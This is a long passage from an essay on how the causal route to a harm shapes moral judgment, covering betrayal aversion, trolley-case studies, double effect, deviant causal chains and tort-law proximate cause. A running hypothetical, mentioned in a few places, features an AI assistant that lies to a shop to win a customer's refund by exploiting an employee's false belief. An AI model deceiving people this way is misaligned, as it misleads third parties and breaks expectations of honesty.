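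Like the polite guest at the fruit tray, the responder cares what the alternatives were, but he is judging someone else's choice instead of his own. Discussing the earlier game with dice, Falk and colleagues say that politicians and business leaders like to announce that "there is no alternative" because people find it harder to blame someone who had no choice. Similarly, a customer might be more forgiving of an assistant that lied to the shop if she believed that the shop ignored honest claims.

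### The risk of betrayal

People also avoid some ways of reaching an outcome before they know what the outcome will be. Bohnet and Zeckhauser designed a game to measure this, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe its payoffs. A player can keep 10 dollars or entrust them to a partner, who then receives 30. The partner can return 15 and keep 15, or return 8 and keep 22. Other participants face a lottery instead of a partner.

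Each participant states the lowest probability of the good result at which she would take the risk. If she cared only about her average winnings, she would accept any probability p for which 15p + 8(1 − p) is at least 10. The lowest such probability is 2/7, or about 29%, whether the 8 dollars would come from bad luck or from a selfish partner.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, made this kind of comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People generally demanded a higher probability of the good result when it depended on another person than when it depended on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the difference at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. If we read those figures as percentage points and apply the payoffs above, people wanted $0.70 to $1.40 more in average winnings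 to rely on a partner rather than on chance.

Ordinary distrust does not explain this, because the question is which odds a person would accept, not which odds she expects. Someone who thinks most partners would keep the 22 dollars can still give the same answer for a partner as for a lottery. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that people dislike betrayal itself, in addition to the money they lose by it.

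### When a computer decides

In DeCaro and colleagues' first experiment, 64 of the 79 students also watched a training program make some of the decisions at random. With one exception, their satisfaction with their results under the program did not differ significantly from their satisfaction under either manager. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that people may mind a random program less than a boss who deliberately overrides them. The ratings are consistent with that but don't establish it, because students were not significantly more satisfied under the program than under the bossy manager.

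A random program is also a poor stand-in for software that decides cases on their merits. Like the dice in Zurich and the lottery in the betrayal experiments, it picks without any reasons. If a shop's software read and rejected a customer's refund claim, she could ask what the reasons were, whether they were good, and who at the shop had decided to let software handle complaints. She might then direct her anger at a person.

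## How the causal route changes moral judgment

In the fairness experiments, people reacted differently to the same loss depending on whether a person or dice caused it. Moral psychologists make similar comparisons using stories in which lives are at stake. The best known are the trolley cases, in which a bystander can either let five people die or act so that one person dies instead.

In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track curves back toward the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a worker whose body stops it. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley.

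In Switch, the five would still be safe if the lone worker jumped clear, so his death is a side effect. In Loop, the trolley would come round and kill the five if he jumped clear, so his death looks like a means of saving them, although many people find it hard to say whether the bystander intends it. In Footbridge, the death is a means, and the bystander also uses personal force by pushing the victim. Switch and Footbridge therefore differ in both the role of the death and the use of personal force. Loop helps to separate these factors because the death looks like a means but the bystander uses no personal force.

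*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the answers of 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Averaged across countries, 81% of visitors would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop was fairly uniform across countries, while the gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied more. Culture may therefore affect people's feelings about pushing a man more than their feelings about using his death.

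These visitors were not typical of their countries. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men, and people who do moral puzzles online may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbors. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had smaller samples from 19 countries and found a significant preference for Switch over Loop in only 11. In two countries, with about 39 people per case, responses leaned slightly the other way. But the gap between Loop and Footbridge was significant in 16 of the 19.

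Some people may refuse to sacrifice anyone because they worry about their reputation. Other studies have found that people trust someone less if he endorses such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues found fewer endorsements in countries where people have little opportunity to replace their friends, and so more reason not to alienate them. But the correlation was similar in all three cases (between 0.56 and 0.67), so this worry seems to affect how many people accept a sacrifice at all, but does little to explain why they prefer one route to another.

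### Action, means and contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three patterns in how people judge equal harms:

- Action: causing harm by doing something is worse than causing it by failing to do something.
- Intention: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.
- Contact: harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming someone without it.

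The pattern for actions is also known as omission bias, a name that already implies a mistake.

In one set of stories used in the test, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The boxcar slows when it hits him, and five people live. Three other stories each change one thing about Evan's. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would have kept the man from falling. Frank pushes the man. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there.

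The 332 participants rated what each man did on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Compared with Evan, they rated Jeff 0.70 points higher on average, Dennis 0.50 points higher and Frank 1.07 points lower. Cushman and colleagues used 18 such pairs and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 17. All but three of the gaps were smaller than one point, so these features changed people's judgments reliably but not usually by much.

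Participants were much worse at explaining some of these judgments than others. Cushman and colleagues showed them pairs of cases they had judged differently and asked why. Their explanations named a difference that could account for the ratings 81% of the time for actions and omissions, 60% for contact, and 32% for means and side effects. Some people said they must have clicked the wrong button, and in 17% of the explanations about means, participants denied that the two cases differed morally. Anyone who compiled a list of moral rules by asking people for their reasons would probably leave out the one about means.

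### Double effect without the shove

The principle of double effect, which separates the terror bomber from the tactical bomber, is an old attempt to state that missing rule. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, quote a modern version by John Mikhail. It permits a normally forbidden act, such as killing, if the person does not directly intend that act, he intends the good effects but not the bad ones, the good outweighs the bad, and no morally better option is available. A bystander in Switch can meet all four conditions, but a bystander in Footbridge cannot, because he intends to push a man into the trolley's path.

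Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, to measure how much people care about the difference between means and side effects. The average gap was 0.87 standard deviations when different people judged the two kinds of case and 0.57 when the same people judged both. But many of these studies compared pushing a man with pulling a switch, which also differ in personal contact. Without personal contact, the gaps shrank to 0.41 and 0.24, and the uncertainty range for the larger figure ran from 0.02 to 0.80.

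The cleanest test compares Loop with Man-in-Front, a case in which a boulder behind the lone worker would stop the trolley anyway. The worker dies in both cases, but only in Loop does saving the five depend on his body. One large study found that 72% of people accepted diverting the trolley in Man-in-Front and 56% in Loop. Two later studies found no difference. In one, 89% accepted it in both cases, and in the other, 77% did. Feltz and May think the studies that found no difference were probably too small to detect a weak effect.

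People also seem to care about means when nobody gets hurt. Feltz and May describe spilled bleach that is about to ruin five rare books. Many people think it acceptable to divert the bleach, even though it will then ruin one other book, but less acceptable to block it with somebody's beloved book. The refund customer complained that her assistant used an employee's false belief as a tool. Her complaint is closer to this case than to Footbridge. If the averages apply here too, such complaints are real but fairly weak on their own.

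### Where the differences come from

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, proposed that most of the influence of actions, means and contact on moral judgment has a simpler explanation than moral rules about each. People see an action as more of a cause than an omission, and a means as more intended than a side effect, even when nothing moral is at stake. Because they condemn causing and intending harm, they condemn harmful actions and harmful means more strongly.

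To test this, Cushman and Young removed the moral content from the stories. In one original story, Ed is driving five sick people to the hospital when a cord hanging from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. In the matching story about an omission, Jack could slow down so that a falling climber could grab the cord, but he drives on. In the new versions, a rock replaces the climber and the driver is late for the theater. Twenty people judged the original stories and twenty judged the new ones.

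Participants saw nothing wrong with knocking a rock off a cliff, but they still rated actions 1.99 points more causal than omissions on a seven-point scale, and 0.69 points more intentional. They rated means 1.15 points more intentional than side effects, but the two did not differ in how causal they seemed. Contact made no significant difference to either rating.

In a second experiment, 500 people judged a burglar who uses a barrel to escape a policeman. In one version, he plans for the barrel to hit a bystander so that the policeman will have to stop and help. In another, he plans for it to make the policeman jump aside, knowing that it will also hit a bystander. If people judge harm used as a means more harshly because it seems more intended, the difference should disappear when the harm is an accident, and it did. When the burglar tried to cause harm and failed, people still rated using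 the bystander as a means worse, by 0.67 points. The comparison between actions and omissions showed roughly the opposite pattern. People rated actions somewhat worse than omissions when the harm was accidental, but not when the attempt failed. These differences were small, and the gap was only 0.17 points even when the burglar meant the harm and caused it.

This explanation works less well for contact. People did not see pushing a rock by hand as more causal or more intentional than moving it some other way, yet they judged Frank a full point more harshly than Evan. Something other than ordinary judgments of cause and intention must explain the difference.

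### Wrongness and punishment

How much the route matters also depends on what we ask people to judge. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with Hal and Peter, who both drive home drunk from a bar and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits and kills a girl, and faces 2.5 to 15 years in prison. Most of us would probably say they behaved equally badly, but it is hard to accept either a fine for Peter or prison for Hal.

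In one story from Cushman's experiments, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she believes it will burn him, whether she wants it to, and whether it does, which gave eight versions of the story. He did the same with seven other stories and calculated how much of the variation in people's answers each factor explained.

| Judgment | What she believed | What she wanted | Whether harm occurred |
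|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Whether it was permissible | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame she deserves | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People judged whether Jenny did wrong almost entirely by what was in her mind, but the burn also mattered when they decided how much to blame or punish her. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) draws the same contrast from a wider set of studies, and adds that praise typically depends less on intention than blame does. We blame people much less for harm they could not control, but we do not reduce our praise in the same way for good results they could not control.

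Cushman and Young found a matching pattern for omissions. People's ratings of actions and omissions differed by 1.34 points when they judged punishment and by 0.97 when they judged wrongness. We would expect this if people see omissions as less causal, and if causing harm matters more for punishment than for wrongness.

In another version, Jenny tries to burn her partner, but he lets go in time and then burns himself on another piece of metal. Her intention and act are the same as when he escapes unharmed, but people blamed her less when he got burned.

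Cushman tested this further with a story about two runners. Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith has a fatal allergy to them. Smith is fine in one version, but in the other he dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, which he was allergic to. When Smith lived, 19.5% of participants would give Brown no prison time, compared with 34.5% when he died. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. Those who sent Brown to prison chose similar sentences in both versions.

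Cushman argues that a death makes people look for its cause, and that once they find the hazelnuts, some never consider what Brown was trying to do. When nobody dies, there is no cause to look for, so they think about his intention instead. Cushman calls this "blame blocking". The poppy-seed result comes from a single pair of stories, but the welding story and its seven companions gave much the same result.

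### Values for actions and values for outcomes

Cushman (2013), in *Action, outcome, and value*, later traced such conflicts to two ways of learning from research on reinforcement learning. Model-free learning attaches a value to an action based on what followed it in the past. Model-based learning uses a causal model of the world to work out what an action would lead to now. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, made a similar proposal and added a third system that responds to rewards and punishments by reflex.

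Suppose a child's value for pushing people starts at 0, each push ends in tears and a scolding, which together are worth −10, and each experience moves the value halfway to the latest result. After three pushes, the value has fallen to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. If he faces the footbridge case as an adult, the value is still −8.75, because it contains no information about trolleys. His model-based system predicts one death instead of five and favors the push. He has no history of being punished for pulling switches, so the two systems conflict much less in Switch.

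Learned aversion plausibly explains the effect of contact, which Cushman and Young could not derive from judgments of cause and intention. It less obviously explains the difference between Switch and Loop. The bystander makes the same movement in both, so the aversion would have to attach to something more abstract, such as aiming at somebody's death. Few people have any experience of killing to learn from, so the aversion must also spread from much smaller harms.

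The proposal does help explain how the refund customer's objection to lying could be non-instrumental even if she learned it from bad results in the past. A model-free value persists even when she knows that nothing bad will happen. If asked why she objects, she may be unable to give a reason beyond the lie itself.

Greene and Young (2020) also put the values of actions and outcomes at the center of moral thinking and note that none of the brain systems involved seems specific to morality. If that is right, a person's aversion to a causal route may work much like her aversion to a food that once made her ill.

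### When the plan works by accident

Davidson's case of the gunman whose shot stampedes a herd of pigs is one example of a deviant causal chain. Davidson also imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. He wanted the man to fall, and this desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

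The gunman meant to shoot, and the unexpected step came between his shot and the death. In the climber's case it came earlier, between his wish and the movement of his hands, and he never meant to let go at that moment. Formal definitions of intention have to deal with both cases.

David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom tested how people judge such events in four studies in 2003. They adapted examples from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In his best-known case, a nephew plans to kill his rich uncle. While driving to the uncle's house, the nephew is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The researchers found that people gave less blame and less praise in such cases, even though the person had intended the result and caused it. Based on their fourth study, they attributed this to gut feeling rather than deliberation.

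That is hard to explain if people check only for a bad intention, a bad result and a causal link between them. The causal chain also has to run in roughly the right way. How far can it deviate, and does it matter whether the person was trying to do something bad?

Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, tested this with 306 Americans. Sam wants to upset his neighbor by shooting a vase that belonged to the neighbor's grandmother. Fred has to break a vase to win a game. Each man fires wildly and misses. Each participant read about one of the men, with one of five endings. In the mildest, the bullet bounces off a rock and hits the vase. In the next, it hits the tire of a passing car, the car strikes a post, and the post knocks down a branch that breaks the vase. The longer endings add a rolling log, a mousetrap and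 a startled squirrel, then a dog. In the most extreme, a boy who has been chasing the squirrel gets frustrated and throws the vase at it.

As the chains grew stranger, people were less willing to say that the man had broken the vase, or had done so intentionally. They also gave him less blame or credit, as Pizarro and his colleagues would have predicted, but these ratings fell the least. At the first four levels, people rated Sam higher than Fred on all three questions. When the boy threw the vase, only the difference between Sam's blame and Fred's credit was still significant.

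We shouldn't make much of that change at the last level. About 30 people read each story, and Sousa and colleagues found no significant evidence overall that the gap between Sam and Fred depended on how strange the chain was. The last ending also differs from the others in kind, because another person decides to throw the vase. Several participants gave this as their reason, saying that the boy had broken it and Sam had not. (Tort law has its own way of dealing with freak routes, which relies largely on whether the harm was foreseeable.)

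Sousa and colleagues explain the gap by saying that "intentionally" has two meanings. It can mean only that a person meant to do something and did it, or also that he did it in the way he planned. When someone has tried to do wrong, his aim matters most, so people tend to use the first meaning. When someone wins a game, we want to know whether he was skilled or just lucky, so more of us use the second. Participants' written explanations fit this fairly well. One defended a high rating by saying that Sam's intention "was fulfilled", while another objected that Fred had not meant to break the vase with a ricochet.

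In *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, Alicke and Rose argue instead that observers first form a good or bad impression of a person and then read the evidence in a way that supports it. If they want to blame the person, they think he caused, intended and foresaw more of what happened. This should happen mostly when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is in freak chains of events.

In one study, people judged a man who stopped on his way to see his dying mother, either to sell drugs to a friend or to help the victims of a car accident. In one version, the delay made him arrive just too late. In another, his mother had died as he was setting out, so the delay made no difference. People blamed the drug dealer more, and saw him as more of a cause, when he would otherwise have arrived in time. Their judgments of the man who helped the accident victims did not depend on whether he would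 have arrived in time. People seem to have counted what would have happened otherwise only against someone they already disapproved of.

In another of their studies, a homeowner shoots a man he finds in his house. The victim is either a dangerous former convict who broke in or a doctor who came to feed the cat. People blamed the homeowner more for shooting the doctor, even if the victim had a brain tumor that would have killed him within weeks. The difference disappeared if the victim suffered a brain aneurysm at almost the moment of the shot. Prejudice about the victim thus stopped affecting blame when the shot was plainly unnecessary for the death.

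Rogers, Alicke and colleagues (2019), in *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, applied this idea to intentions. In their scenario, Melissa hears an intruder and fires at a window to scare him off. The bullet ricochets and misses the man, her neighbor, by less than an inch. The 93 student participants read either that everyone disliked Melissa or that everyone disliked the neighbor. Those who read that Melissa was disliked rated her intent to injure him at 4.69 on average on an 11-point scale, compared with 3.20 among the others. They also thought the harm was more foreseeable.

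Bias isn't the only possible explanation. A quarrelsome person may be more likely to want to hurt a neighbor, so her character is some evidence of what she intended. But the students also said that the dislikable Melissa had come closer to killing him (9.53 compared with 8.00), although the bullet missed by the same distance. It is hard to see how her character could be evidence of how close she came.

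### Are these judgments mistakes?

If people object to a route only because they have made a mistake, they may want to give up the objection once they notice. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has long argued that omission bias is a mistake of this kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a choice is right depends on what the person choosing can expect to result from it.
2. A harmful action and a harmful omission can have the same expected results.
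3. In such cases, neither is worse than the other.
4. People nevertheless judge the action worse.
5. Their judgment is therefore mistaken.

Baron's strongest example is vaccination. In 1990, he and Ilana Ritov found that many people would refuse a vaccine for a child if it might itself cause death, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. This refusal is hard to defend by appealing to the child's rights, because the same child faces both risks and would presumably prefer the smaller one.

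In the trolley cases, however, the person who dies is not one of those who benefit. Warren Quinn holds that a person's right not to be killed is stronger than their right to be saved. Someone who agrees with Quinn will reject the claim that only expected results count. Baron's argument relies on that claim, so it cannot persuade her. She could agree with Baron about vaccines and still refuse to push the man.

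She might also deny that the action and the omission are alike in every other respect. People seem to believe that someone who acts causes more of the harm. Baron and two colleagues found in 1991 that people who judged an action worse were more likely to say this, and most of them gave it as their reason. Baron could answer that the climber would have survived if Jack had slowed down, just as he would have survived if Ed had. But that shows that the two drivers were equally causes of his death only if causing something is just making a difference to it, and the case of Franz and Hans gives us reason to doubt that.

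Some evidence suggests that people abandon the distinction between doing and allowing harm when they compare their options directly. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated two choices together, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether someone did it or allowed it. But when Cushman and colleagues' participants saw their two judgments side by side, they denied that actions and omissions differed morally in only 2% of their explanations. They had already rated the two differently, though, and may not have wanted to take those ratings back.

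The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene makes a different argument about Footbridge, which does not begin by assuming that only results matter:

1. People object to pushing the man largely because it involves personal force.
2. Personal force is morally irrelevant.
3. A judgment that depends on something irrelevant is not good evidence about what is right.
4. The common objection to pushing the man is therefore not good evidence that pushing him is wrong.

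To support the claim that force is irrelevant, Greene imagines a friend who phones from the tracks for advice. You would hardly tell him that the answer depends on whether he has to push the man or can use a switch. Many of Cushman and colleagues' participants seem to agree. They could usually identify contact as the difference between two cases but were often unwilling to defend it as a moral reason.

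It is less certain how much of the objection depends on force. Without contact, people still judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, though the gap is smaller. Awad and colleagues found that fewer people accepted the sacrifice in Loop than in Switch, although neither involves a push. Greene replies that action, means and force together, rather than separately, set off a mental alarm that responds to typical acts of violence. Feltz and May point out that this does not easily explain why people care about means when the damage is to books or money.

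They also suggest that contact might help people notice something that does matter morally, that somebody is using the victim as a means. Contact would then be no part of the reason for the judgment, just as we need open eyes to see that an apple is red but don't call it red because our eyes are open. Their figures are compatible with this, but defenders of double effect usually think we can see the difference between means and side effects without such help.

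Even if Greene is right about force, that does not show that the bystander should push. His argument removes one piece of evidence against pushing, and a person may have others, such as a considered belief that nobody should use another person's body without consent. She could apply that belief to Loop as well and refuse to divert the trolley there. But she could no longer cite her horror at the push as proof that she is right.

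Few people, whatever their moral theory, would defend treating Brown more lightly because his rival died of something else. He did the same thing with the same aim whether or not there were hazelnuts in the salad. Someone who punishes attempts should punish him in both versions, and someone who punishes only those who cause harm should punish him in neither.

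## What tort law asks about the route from conduct to harm

Suppose an adult carelessly gives a child a loaded pistol, and the child breaks a bystander's toe, either by accidentally firing the pistol or by dropping it. The adult is equally careless and the injury is the same in both cases, but the bystander can expect the adult to pay only if the gun went off. As Anthony Sebok explains in a 2021 review for the online law journal Jotwell, handing over the pistol was careless because somebody might get shot, not because the pistol is heavy.

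Tort law allows people to sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully harmed them. It is a good test of how much the causal route matters because judges, unlike people rating cases on a seven-point scale, have to decide whether one person owes another money, and they usually have to explain why. Tort law also requires the conduct to have led to harm, which criminal law often does not. As Knobe and Shapiro point out in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), a gunman who shoots at someone and misses can go to prison for attempted murder, but his target cannot sue him for battery.

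Courts in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States usually require a careless act to be both a factual cause of the harm and a proximate cause, meaning that it is connected to the harm in the right way for liability. The adult who handed over the pistol was a factual cause of the broken toe in both versions, but a proximate cause only in the first.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

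An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts start with this test for factual causation and usually need no other, but it can be hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes someone who wrongfully destroys a life preserver on a tugboat. A crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The court must decide whether anybody would have thought of the life preserver and thrown it far enough and soon enough to save him. It must also decide what to imagine in place of the wrongful act. The crewman might have lived if the life preserver had been intact, but perhaps the heavy seas would have destroyed it anyway. The refund example raised the same difficulty, because the answer depended on whether an honest claim would have replaced the false one.

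The but-for test fails outright in cases of overdetermination, in which there is more than one sufficient cause. Two campers carelessly start fires. The fires merge and burn down a house that either of them would have destroyed alone. Without the first camper's fire the house would still have burned down, and the same goes for the second camper's. Under the but-for test, neither camper caused the loss, and the owner gets nothing because two people wronged her instead of one. Courts reject this result and hold both campers liable. (Computer scientists who define harm by what would have happened otherwise face the same problem.)

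Suppose the first fire destroys the house an hour before the second arrives. The second would have destroyed it too, so again neither fire is a but-for cause. This time courts hold only the first camper liable, because the house was already destroyed when the second camper's fire reached it. Lawyers call this preemption, since one sufficient cause prevents another from taking effect. Franz, the SS officer whose colleague would have killed the prisoner in his absence, is in the first camper's position.

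The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that handles both cases. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, a phrase that lawyers shorten to NESS. A sufficient set is a group of conditions that together were enough for the harm, and the act is necessary to it if the rest of the group would not have been enough. For the merged fires, the test works as follows:

1. Take the first camper's fire, the dry weather and the house in its path, and leave out the second fire.
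2. These conditions were enough to destroy the house.
3. Without the first fire, the weather and the house's location would not have been enough, so the first fire is a cause.
4. The same reasoning, with the fires exchanged, makes the second fire a cause.

If the second camper's fire arrives after the house has already burned down, his set of conditions is incomplete because it lacks a house to destroy. The test also works when no single act is enough. If three people push a car over a cliff and any two could have done it, none of them was a but-for cause. But each was a necessary member of a pair that could have done it, so all three are causes under this test.

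A skeptic could object that the NESS test gets preemption right only because we already know the answer. For a fire to count as a cause, we require that the house still be standing when it arrives, and we do so because we know that the first fire destroyed the house. I think this is a fair objection to the test as a definition of causation, but not a serious one to its use in court, where witnesses can usually establish which fire came first.

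Another repair keeps the but-for test and describes the harm more precisely. In the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, the question is whether the house would have burned down exactly when, where and how it did without a given fire. With only one fire it would probably have burned a little differently, so each of the merged fires counts as a cause. In effect, the description of the outcome now includes part of the route. But the house would also have burned a little differently if the wind had been lighter or the owner had painted the porch, so a precise enough description makes almost everything nearby a cause of the harm.

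Courts treat failures to act differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When each of two failures was enough for the harm, courts mostly hold nobody liable, even if everyone involved had a duty to act. For example, a driver might not brake for a pedestrian, in a car whose brakes would not have worked because a garage neglected to repair them. Correcting one failure would not have prevented the accident, just as putting out one fire would not have saved the house, so something else must explain why courts treat the cases differently. It may be the old distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

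### Which causes count

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes, and the NESS test does not fix this. Henry VIII's obesity and the oxygen in the air over England were probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few historians would list them among its causes. Courts narrow the list by requiring proximate cause. They have no single clear definition of it and rely on several rules that sometimes conflict.

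The best-known rule concerns foreseeability. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, the Privy Council, which hears appeals from parts of the Commonwealth, decided that a careless person is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Under the related risk rule, which Sebok applies to the pistol, the harm must come from one of the dangers that made the conduct careless. If someone drops a can of nitroglycerin and it cuts a bystander's toe, and the bystander bleeds to death, the death falls outside the risk because the danger that made the conduct careless was an explosion.

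Neither rule easily explains the attacker's liability when the victim has an unusually thin skull. If a blow that would only have bruised an ordinary person kills this victim, the attacker is liable for the death, even if the condition was rare and impossible to detect.

Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, describe a golfer who carelessly hits a man in the face with her club. Lightning kills him on the way to the hospital. He would not have been there but for the blow, yet the golfer is not liable for his death. She would be liable if the blow had killed him because his skull was unusually thin, even though the two deaths are about equally unlikely and equally outside her control. The difference is that the thin skull was there before the blow, whereas the lightning came afterwards. Courts that considered only how badly people had behaved would have no reason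 to distinguish the two cases. The timing matters only if courts also consider how the conduct led to the harm, and treat conditions present at the start differently from later events.

The golfer's carelessness did not make lightning more likely to strike this man. A Pennsylvania court relied on the same point in an 1899 case. Because a train was speeding, it reached a spot just as a tree fell there. A slower or faster train would have missed the tree. Speeding makes many accidents more likely, but it does not make a train more likely to be hit by a falling tree.

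Another person's decision can also end a defendant's liability. If I drop a cigarette in dry brush and a stranger pours gasoline on the smoldering spot, the fire is the stranger's doing. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of such cases in 1959. As Summers explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018), they thought that judges, like everyone else, pick out as causes free and deliberate human acts and whatever is abnormal in the circumstances. That is why we usually blame a fire on a short circuit or a dropped cigarette and not on the oxygen in the room, though we might well blame the oxygen in a laboratory that takes care to exclude it.

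On this account, a later event of either kind can break the chain between an earlier act and the harm. Some decisions fit this account well. When somebody carelessly knocked a victim over the edge of a dangerous drop, an Illinois court held the municipality liable for leaving the drop unguarded. Courts did not hold the municipality liable in similar cases where somebody pushed the victim on purpose.

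Medical mistakes are harder to explain. In one case, a careless driver broke a woman's hip, a doctor treated it badly, and the driver was liable for the additional harm. In another, a railroad's negligence gave a worker a hernia, and a surgeon confused him with another patient and operated on the wrong side. The railroad was not liable for the surgeon's mistake. Hart and Honoré argued that the first doctor's mistake was not fully voluntary, since he did not intend the harm, and that the surgeon's was highly abnormal. Knobe and Shapiro find both claims strained, because the doctor was in control of his actions and gross stupidity is not contrary to human nature. The obvious difference is that the surgeon behaved worse, but Hart and Honoré could not appeal to it because they wanted to explain causation without morality.

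Judges often say that they decide such questions by common sense. Jane Stapleton, a leading critic, calls this "an empty slogan" that hides policy reasons. Summers replies that psychologists have since found evidence for both of Hart and Honoré's principles, so judges may be reasoning as they say they are. Even if he is right, a litigant can reasonably expect a judge to name the principle.

### The lamp and the cover

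How much of a route does someone have to foresee? Two British decisions from 1963 seem to give different answers.

One November evening in 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and red paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took one of the lamps and went in to explore. After they had climbed out, the boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporized and exploded. The flames rose thirty feet, and the boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

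In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because, although anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself with a lamp, experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them. Lord Guest thought that the explosion was just one way in which a paraffin lamp could burn someone. Lord Jenkins imagined a boy who upset a lamp over himself, and thought it could hardly be right to compensate him if the lamp set his clothes alight but not if it exploded in his face.

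Lord Reid said it was no defense that the lamp, a known danger, had behaved unpredictably. But he added that if a new and unexpected factor had intervened, that factor might have been the cause instead of the workmen's carelessness. He took an example from an earlier case, in which visitors to a tearoom spilled a hot urn over some children. If the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, Glasgow Corporation, which occupied the premises, would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children away.

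Nine months later, the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Somebody at a factory had accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Factories had used such covers for over twenty years without anyone suspecting a danger. Experiments after the accident showed that the material gave off water at high temperatures, which turned to steam and threw the liquid out.

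Everyone knew that a falling object might splash hot liquid onto somebody nearby, so Doughty's lawyer argued that the eruption was only a bigger splash, just as the explosion in Edinburgh had been only a bigger fire. The trial judge had awarded Doughty 150 pounds, but the Court of Appeal gave him nothing. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had called the Edinburgh explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable", yet he found it "quite unrealistic" to describe the eruption as a variant of splashing.

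The injuries can't easily explain why the two cases came out differently, since both victims suffered burns of a foreseeable sort. Brady, in *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness* (1965), concludes that the accident must also be of a foreseeable kind. But this test doesn't settle the cases, because any accident belongs to many kinds. Doughty should have won if the kind is "hot liquid escapes and burns someone", and the boy should have lost if it is "paraffin vapor explodes". The same problem arose with the guest at the garden party, whose preferences were separable or not depending on how finely we divided the ways of getting a chair.

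Lord Justice Diplock distinguished the cases better by asking what the factory should have done differently to protect Doughty. The only known danger was a splash reaching about a foot from the bath, so the factory had a duty not to splash people by knocking things in. No splash touched Doughty. His own lawyer accepted that, given what anyone knew at the time, putting the cover in on purpose would not have been negligent, so knocking it in by accident could not be worse. In the Edinburgh case, by contrast, the workmen should have kept children away from the lamps and the hole, and they failed to protect the child who got hurt.

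Brady thinks lawyers will come to regard this as the true distinction, and I think it reconciles the two results. It does not entirely remove the problem of description, because a court that described the factory's duty as keeping molten cyanide away from people, by whatever route, might still have found for Doughty. But under Diplock's approach the court at least has a reason to prefer one description, since people can take precautions only against dangers they have some way of knowing about.

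Most details of the causal route therefore don't matter in law. The boy didn't need to show that anyone could have foreseen the vapor, or even the fall. Someone could predict these verdicts without a complete record of what happened, but she would need to know not only who got burned but also what danger the defendant should have guarded against, and whether that danger was the one that hurt the victim.

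### Intended harm by an unintended route

According to an old legal maxim, no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. A poisoner who mails candy across the country can't argue that the victim lived too far away. But courts deny liability when the harm comes about in a freakish way, even if it is freakish only relative to the defendant's plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the two rules nearly conflict. A man sets a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger who likes explosions then relights it, or lightning does, and the guard dies. Under the usual rules on intervening causes, the bomber did not legally cause the death. The risk rule does not explain this result, because the guard died in exactly the way the bomber foresaw.

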